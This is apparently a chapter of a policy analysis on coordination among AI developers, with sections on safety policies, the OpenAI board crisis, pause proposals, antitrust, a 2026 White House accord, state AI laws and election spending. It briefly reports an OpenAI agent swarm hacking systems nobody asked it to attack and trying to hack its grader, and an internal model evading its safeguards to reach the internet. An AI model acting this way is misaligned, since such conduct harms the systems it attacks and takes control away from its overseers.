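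### The race to the top

Anthropic's defence is what Amodei calls the race to the top, which he defines as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like pressure to spread them. Other companies can copy published safety methods, and good practices attract the best staff. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

He describes how the pressure works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

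In the game between two developers, the extra recruits raise the payoff for taking a strong precaution alone. This incentive should work best for precautions that outsiders can see and that cost little. Publishing a safety policy meets both conditions much better than delaying a profitable model does.

The record is consistent with AI developers copying one another's safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain had asked companies for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish them at the Seoul summit the following May. Some of the later policies would probably have appeared without Anthropic's example.

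Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company can also set an example from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the method still works to some extent from behind. So they disagree about how much extra influence a lead brings, and whether that influence is worth the extra speed.

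They also disagree about whether Anthropic's standards are good enough. Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate, so he thinks persuading others to match them is too small a benefit to justify a faster race. He likes the hiring story but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them a job at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

Suppose the AI industry's risk of causing a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and the competition Anthropic adds raises it to 24%. Anthropic's example would then have to cut the risk by a sixth to bring it back to 20%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the hiring evidence comes from a chief executive with an obvious interest in the answer.

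### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision moments before the public did.

Over the weekend Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, also sided with the staff. Within five days Altman was back, and three of those four directors had lost their seats.

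The staff had solved a coordination problem. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer, and the growing list of names on a letter showed each employee how many others were ready to go. The directors had no comparable way to reassure potential supporters. They had not secured a successor who would stay on their side, and they had given staff no evidence to weigh against the company's possible collapse.

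Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board kept its plan secret because it expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out. Telling Microsoft or senior staff might have ended the attempt before it began. But the board could have prepared a fuller explanation for the day of the announcement without warning anyone.

Accounts differ on whether the board removed Altman over safety. Toner said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted too quickly and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The employees'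 motives are also unclear, because many were about to sell shares at a high price and stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed.

The episode fits the stag hunt better than the unilateralist's curse. The directors' move could succeed only if staff and investors accepted it, and the directors didn't find out beforehand whether they would. The unilateralist's curse is a poor fit because a majority of directors agreed to the move.

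### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise was generous, but OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI.

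In its 2023 policy, Anthropic set a more concrete trigger, promising to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its capacity to make them safe. At Seoul in 2024, the 16 companies similarly promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to allow itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Each exception makes sense for the company that writes it, because a promise kept by one developer does little against a danger that another has already released. But together the exceptions make every company's promise depend on the least careful developer. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping comparable safeguards, there is a 41% chance that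 at least one will not.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. In its new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

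In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes a company statement that makes the same argument, that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

A developer could give this reason honestly in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it would pause if it trusted the others to pause, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on even then. Anthropic's 2023 promise had offered rivals some assurance. Withdrawing it gave every other developer a little less reason to expect restraint, even if Anthropic was right that pausing alone would have achieved nothing.

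### The call for a slowdown

Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The swarm did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the entire internet.

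He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that researchers had plenty to learn from and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

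Amodei's plan has three steps, which need increasing amounts of cooperation:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

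The first step matters most for coordination, because evaluators inside a company can tell its rivals whether it is keeping its commitments. Altman replied the same day in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that pacing was needed, said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. This is probably the clearest example of the race to the top, though OpenAI had its own reasons to act after the Hugging Face attack.

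*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, collects other endorsements that followed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

Musk wanted competitors to test one another's models for a week or two before release, because he doubted that government officials would know what to look for. Hassabis wanted a standards body, probably funded by industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI wanted common testing requirements in federal law. These plans could be combined, but each gives a different party the power to say that a model isn't ready.

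Even the central term was vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might not arrive. Altman's version was modest, with progress still rapid but slower than it could be.

### The refusals

Mark Zuckerberg said that each company should ensure its own models were safe. He argued that developers already had an incentive to train at a safe pace, partly because they faced "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed one of its models, Muse, for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, told reporters that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". He said companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,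 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

If Zuckerberg is right, there is no coordination problem, because a company that bears the full cost of its accidents will take the strong precaution whatever its rivals do. Amodei and Mowshowitz both answer that liability is necessary but insufficient. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage would bear at most a fifth of it, and a large enough disaster might leave no working courts. Liability also works slowly, while developers decide every day how fast to train.

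Nvidia and Meta had commercial reasons to refuse a slowdown, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips and Meta was behind the leaders. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for proposing one. Karpf points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI, and slowing every company down tends to preserve the leader's position. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think it justifies letting the industry regulate itself.

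ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and foreign competition, and notes that the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. Trump's opposition removed the most obvious route to Amodei's second step, which relied on government help.

### The antitrust question

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Good intentions are a weak defence. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself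 was unsafe.

An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models could look similar. Other forms of cooperation carry less risk:

| Action | Likely position under US antitrust law |
| --- | --- |
| One company delays its own model | Lawful if it decides alone |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected as political petitioning |
| Companies share methods for testing safety | Usually acceptable if they don't exchange commercial plans |
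| Companies agree when to train or release models | Risky without government authority |

Antitrust law poses the most difficulty for an assurance contract, in which each developer agrees to wait if the rest do. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals follow might draw scrutiny from regulators, who have sometimes treated such offers as invitations to collude. Uncertainty about the law can deter companies from cooperating even if no regulator would bring a case. Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

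Others think companies exaggerate the problem. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks that would not need one. That suspicion has some basis, since an exemption broad enough to permit a joint pause might also let the largest companies divide the market between them. A government could reduce that danger by approving a specific agreement with an end date and outside monitoring, but in September 2026 the White House did not want such an agreement.

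### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking, independent assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing them, and he continued to oppose federal legislation.

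Meta and Nvidia could sign because the four points did not require anybody to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An agreement that needs every major company will usually settle near what the least willing one accepts. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", and he may be right, because companies could later make stronger promises and have outside auditors check them.

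The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Each company was to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews were due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Public deadlines make it easier to see who has fallen behind, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still give it little to examine.

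### What the companies did

Anthropic went further than the accord on 30 November. It had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January to address safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

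The table separates what each company said about a coordinated slowdown from what it had done by early December.

| Company | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Relevant acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Began working with embedded evaluators; delayed pre-training |
| OpenAI | Endorsed it | Delayed training after a security failure; put off selling shares to the public |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Signed the accord |
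| xAI | Musk endorsed it | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Rejected it | Signed the accord; says it delayed a model for its own reasons |
| Nvidia | Rejected it | Signed the accord |

Developers' support for a slowdown only loosely predicts these acts. Meta rejected the idea but reports a delay of months, while two companies whose leaders endorsed it are not known to have delayed anything as a result. None of the three delays was part of an agreement. OpenAI was responding to its own failure and would have had reason to stop even without rivals.

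Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic was ahead. The delay seems to conflict with the view that pausing alone achieves little, but a short delay sacrifices much less than an open-ended pause. It may also follow from the February policy, which retained a promise to delay when Anthropic was leading and the risk was significant. Both conditions arguably held by November. How much Anthropic sacrifices depends on when training would otherwise have begun, and it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

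Anthropic also announced an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. If each generation takes 90 days and the wait adds fully to that time, the number of generations a year falls from about 4.1 to 3.5. The rule would have more effect if AI began improving itself very quickly. A 14-day cycle would become a 28-day one, and however fast the research went, Anthropic could produce no more than 26 generations a year, while a competitor without the rule would not face that limit.

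Amodei wants to turn such steps into law. His proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Both companies now say they want rules that would bind themselves and their rivals, as one would expect if they doubted that promises alone would hold.

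### Which game are the developers playing?

Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to assume an arms race. If the winner's system is likely to kill the winner along with everyone else, each developer has a selfish reason to hold back. Coordination might then be fairly easy. It would not need a world government, because people have often avoided dangerous or disreputable technologies through shared norms, ordinary regulation and their own caution. Much of the work would be convincing people of the danger.

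Others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that slows down loses customers and investors to its rivals, and a country that slows down loses the lead to China. Both views can follow from the same game with different estimates of the risk.

Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. Each values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. A developer that races alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If both slow down, the risk of disaster is 5%, so the outcome is worth 0.95 × (1 + 0.4)/2, or 0.665, to each.

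| Risk of disaster if anyone races | Value of racing alone | Game | Confidence needed to slow down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 40% | 0.6 | Stag hunt | 73% |
| 70% | 0.3 | Stag hunt | 20% |

The game changes at a risk of about 34%. Developers who put the risk well above that will hold back if they are moderately confident that their rival will too, while those who put it well below will race even if they are certain their rival will not. A disagreement about the size of the risk can therefore determine whether developers face a coordination problem or a conflict. Zuckerberg and Huang seem to think that careful competition is safe enough, so telling them that Anthropic and OpenAI are willing to slow down probably would not change their minds.

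One sceptic can also give the other developers reason to race. As in the earlier race models, a developer that knows its rival will race should race too, unless joining adds a lot of danger. With these payoffs, if one racer creates a 40% risk, a developer should stay out when joining would raise the risk above about 66%. Grace's case is strongest when a developer's own restraint lowers the risk this much.

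The autumn's record fits a stag hunt for Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time while letting them keep their commercial advantage, and Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both companies also made some sacrifices before they had a binding agreement. But these sacrifices were small compared with the revenue at stake, and players in a prisoner's dilemma also have good reason to praise cooperation. A better test will come if embedded evaluators confirm that one company is holding back and its rivals must decide whether to overtake it.

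American companies can't slow down indefinitely without losing their lead over China. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up relatively little. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but preserved each side's deterrent. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with China. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

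In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

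They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If an extra year or two is enough, American companies might be able to take that time without losing their lead over China, and a domestic agreement could solve most of the problem. If it takes a decade, the largest part of the problem would be left to the US and Chinese governments, even if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI coordinated perfectly.

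## The record of campaigns and laws

Campaigners for AI rules can find it hard to cooperate, even though they, unlike developers, have no customers to lose. They compete for attention and funding, and they often disagree about which harms a law should prevent.

### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

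Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied within days. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of its requests, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought hype about powerful AI overshadowed these requests. They mainly wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems.

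The signatories had also asked for audits, a dedicated regulator and liability for harm. The two sides could therefore have written a joint list of demands, though the labs might have ignored it as well.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the split between the AI "ethics" and "alignment" camps to their separate academic origins. The ethics camp grew out of research on biased algorithms and the social study of technology. The alignment camp took its problems from mid-twentieth-century control theory, and many of its members now come from a community formed around preventing human extinction. The two camps rarely worked together, so they often talked past each other when press coverage and open letters put them in the same debate.

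The alignment and ethics camps disagree partly because they have different expectations and values. People in the alignment camp generally expect that someone will eventually build AI agents that nobody can control, while people in the ethics camp consider this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The alignment camp tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Better communication could correct a false impression of the other side's demands, but it would not remove either difference.

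Bristow and colleagues argue that the split makes it harder for people to trust one another and cooperate. When opinions sort into two blocs, fewer people can vouch for an idea to the other side, and those who privately disagree with their own bloc may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Bristow and colleagues fear that party politics could then take over the debate and block regulation, as they think happened with climate change and COVID-19. These harms are plausible, but they do not measure them. As a precaution, they withheld some references and did not name the people who had commented on drafts, which is a small piece of evidence about the atmosphere.

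Some ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and labour. If so, even a sincere safety campaign could unintentionally undermine another group's work, and goodwill alone could not settle the grievance. Bristow and colleagues suggest testing such claims, for example by checking whether attention to one set of harms reduces attention to the other.

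### California's two attempts

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and a youth group now called Encode AI. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk.

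Other safety actors were less willing to support the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if it were amended to drop a planned new agency and to let California sue developers only after harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener accepted several of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill without fully endorsing it. A more favourable view is that the amendments gave an already controversial bill a better chance. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, then urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it.

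Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises his concerns as the bill's breadth and the risk of stifling innovation. Newsom also objected that the bill covered models according to their size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and one of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

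Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met similar federal or European commitments.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
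| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

On one reading, the veto of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. The veto led the governor to commission the expert report, and having commissioned it, he had good reason to sign a bill based on it. SB 53 also looked moderate next to SB 1047, and a year of public argument had taught legislators about the subject.

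On the other reading, the first bill set its supporters back. California didn't get its law until a year later, and that law lacked the audits and the duty of care. The fight also alerted the industry. Rogelberg dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections from SB 1047, and in 2025 opponents of state laws took their case to Congress.

If Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024, the sponsors of the stronger bill he vetoed lost a year by asking for more. If not, they may have lost little, because they would have had no law that year anyway. New York offers a partial comparison. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Both governors ended up signing transparency laws, though only Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill first.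 This is weak evidence that the veto made little difference, because New York was copying California by then.

### What to accept in exchange for a federal law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

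Safety groups mostly united against the 2025 moratorium, which offered them little in return. A better offer in June 2026 divided them more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading oversight, and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, Congress would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

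The draft would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, but state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, which SB 53 does not require. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

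Safety advocates agreed in opposing the text but gave different reasons:

| Who | Position on preemption |
| --- | --- |
| Brad Carson, Americans for Responsible Innovation | A "generational mistake", because it turns a minimum standard into a maximum |
| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | A federal law should protect at least as much as it overrides |
| Anthropic | Acceptable only if Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
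| Bullock | The draft is the best federal framework so far, but preemption makes it net-negative |

Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that state laws did far more for children and consumers. Anthropic set out its condition in *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced its support for another group that Carson helps to lead. Carson may therefore also object to the terms of preemption rather than to preemption in every form. Americans for Responsible Innovation nonetheless ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She was one of the few Democrats trying to negotiate federal safety rules with Republicans.

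The choice resembles the game Bach or Stravinsky, except that the groups already have state laws to fall back on. Suppose a group values a strong federal law at 10, the draft at 6, and the existing state laws at 4. It should hold out if the strong law has more than a one-in-three chance of passing later. If lawsuits and federal pressure reduced the value of the state laws to 1, that threshold would rise to 56%. The administration can therefore make a weak federal law more attractive to safety groups by weakening state laws, without improving the federal one.

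A group that cares most about children might value the draft at only 3. It should then refuse the draft even if a better law is very unlikely, because it would rather keep the state laws. Telling this group about the other group's plan would not change its decision, but rewriting the draft to protect child-safety laws explicitly might, since part of the dispute is about what the text covers. The drafters say it affects only laws about AI development, while some critics expect it to affect more.

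Congress had not enacted preemption by late November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had fought every federal attempt since the December order, argued that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Under that argument, Congress could still preempt them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), which makes a stronger bill more likely, but Trump can still veto one.

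### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded largely by technology investors and OpenAI's president, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose it. Public First's organisers reportedly joked about naming their group "z16a", a play on "a16z", the nickname of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors (Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*).

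These two networks want different laws, and each would prefer the other to have less money, so sharing their plans would not end the conflict. The effect on the rest of the safety camp is less obvious.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had prohibited spending the money on election advertising. Many journalists had assumed the opposite, and Transformer argued that this mistaken belief had probably helped Public First by making it look like a credible counterweight when it might be a "paper tiger". Anthropic attached the same restriction to a second $20 million in July. Amodei had personally given $1 million to the network's super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO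 donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Only a quarter of the total came from Anthropic. The organisers credited a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates who supported regulation. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million by the spring.

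The main fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

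Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Safety donors had therefore spent about $15 million on a race between two candidates who largely agreed with them. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks also wanted to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to fear attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know that somebody would defend them.

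Legislators face a coordination problem. A legislator who backs strict rules alone is an easy target, but Leading the Future could not have attacked everyone. Its $125 million could have paid for about 15 campaigns the size of the one against Bores, and Congress has 535 voting members. A promise to defend anyone attacked makes it safer to go first. Bores's defeat made that promise look less valuable, although Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had also given $10 million to support Lasher.

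The attack may have backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so because Encode campaigns for AI safety laws. Public First's larger sum also helped Bores. In an article on Encode AI's website, Carson says that Public First would welcome another fight because this one drew attention to AI safety. Kovacevich dismisses this as spin after an embarrassing loss.

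It is hard to judge the networks' influence from their other results. A CNBC analysis posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu found that in primaries up to July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did everyone Public First had backed except Bores. But such groups usually back incumbents, who nearly always win. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its most expensive effort in a competitive race failed, and most Republicans backed by either network lost.

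The order of events suggests that the safety side's money did not provoke the resistance, at least at first, because Leading the Future existed before Public First and before Anthropic's donation. Kovacevich blames Anthropic's earlier support for state laws, without which "I don’t think any of this would have happened necessarily." He may be right about the trigger, but investors who expected to lose money under those laws had reason to organise against them no matter which safety group promoted them. There is better evidence that the resistance provoked the safety side's fundraising. Public First's founders said they were responding to Leading the Future, and donations to Public First surged after the attacks.

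The contest may still damage the credibility of other safety groups. On the night of the primary, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher still supported strict regulation, so the cause did not lose a vote. But critics already suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Voters and legislators who see AI safety as one company's project might extend that suspicion to groups that take none of its money. No poll or study in this record measures how often that happens.

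Some of the public anger had little to do with either network's message. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November general election. Fiefia, the Utah legislator whom the White House had pressured, attacked the AI super PACs during a state Senate race and won. Candidates could evidently support AI rules and gain by criticising AI money, which is awkward for a safety group that depends on that money.

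### Does seeking influence invite backlash?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a broader version of this argument in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and models private. Ngo stresses that these actions can be right and that the people taking them need not be selfish. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group wants power for good reasons or for its own sake.

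Second, he claims that society resists anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their motives. His examples are public criticism of billionaire funding, hostile journalism, and a movement for openly released AI that grew partly in opposition to the safety community. Third, he expects these struggles to become riskier as AI grows more important, because people who are very good at winning power will join in.

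Ngo recommends work that people are likely to see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much control. He also wants safety advocates to care less about whether officials already share their worries and more about whether those officials are competent. Above all, he warns against believing it is one's job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone with that belief will try to control people who might spoil the plan, which will provoke resistance and lead them to seek still more control.

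The argument is that safety groups face a coordination problem, because the group that acts gets the influence while all of them share the backlash. Suppose each of ten groups can take a step that gives it influence worth 3 but causes backlash worth 5, split equally among the ten. A group that takes the step alone gains 2.5, but if all ten take it, each ends up 2 worse off. A group that counted the harm to the others would hold back, because the step does the cause more harm than good.

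Ngo does not show that real backlash is this large. Some of his examples would probably have happened anyway, since companies that release their models openly have commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. He also concedes that people easily overrate bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity itself. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers resent the alignment camp's success in placing sympathetic people in influential positions, which gives his second claim some independent support.

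In a later review posted below the essay, a reader accepts Ngo's facts but considers his advice nearly irrelevant. The reader argues that under the present US electoral system, any issue Americans care about will become partisan, however modestly its advocates behave. Safety groups would then face a trade-off that Ngo's advice cannot remove, because they need public attention to pass laws but that attention would make the issue more partisan.

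The 2026 elections fit parts of both views. Leading the Future gathered power openly and met the kind of resistance that Ngo predicts, so his second claim also applies to the safety community's opponents. AI safety was not yet a simply partisan issue, since both networks funded candidates from each party and a Utah Republican won while defending state AI rules. But Republicans backed by Public First lost, which left it with fewer allies in that party, and some other groups already wanted to make AI safety a Democratic issue. A group could follow Ngo's advice and still see its rivals make the issue partisan.

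If safety groups had spent nothing in 2026, a legislator attacked by Leading the Future would have had fewer defenders, and other legislators might have concluded that supporting AI rules was too risky. Ngo's argument is more persuasive against private influence, such as quietly placing allies in government, than against public campaigning by groups that disclose their donors.

### Chip controls and cooperation with China

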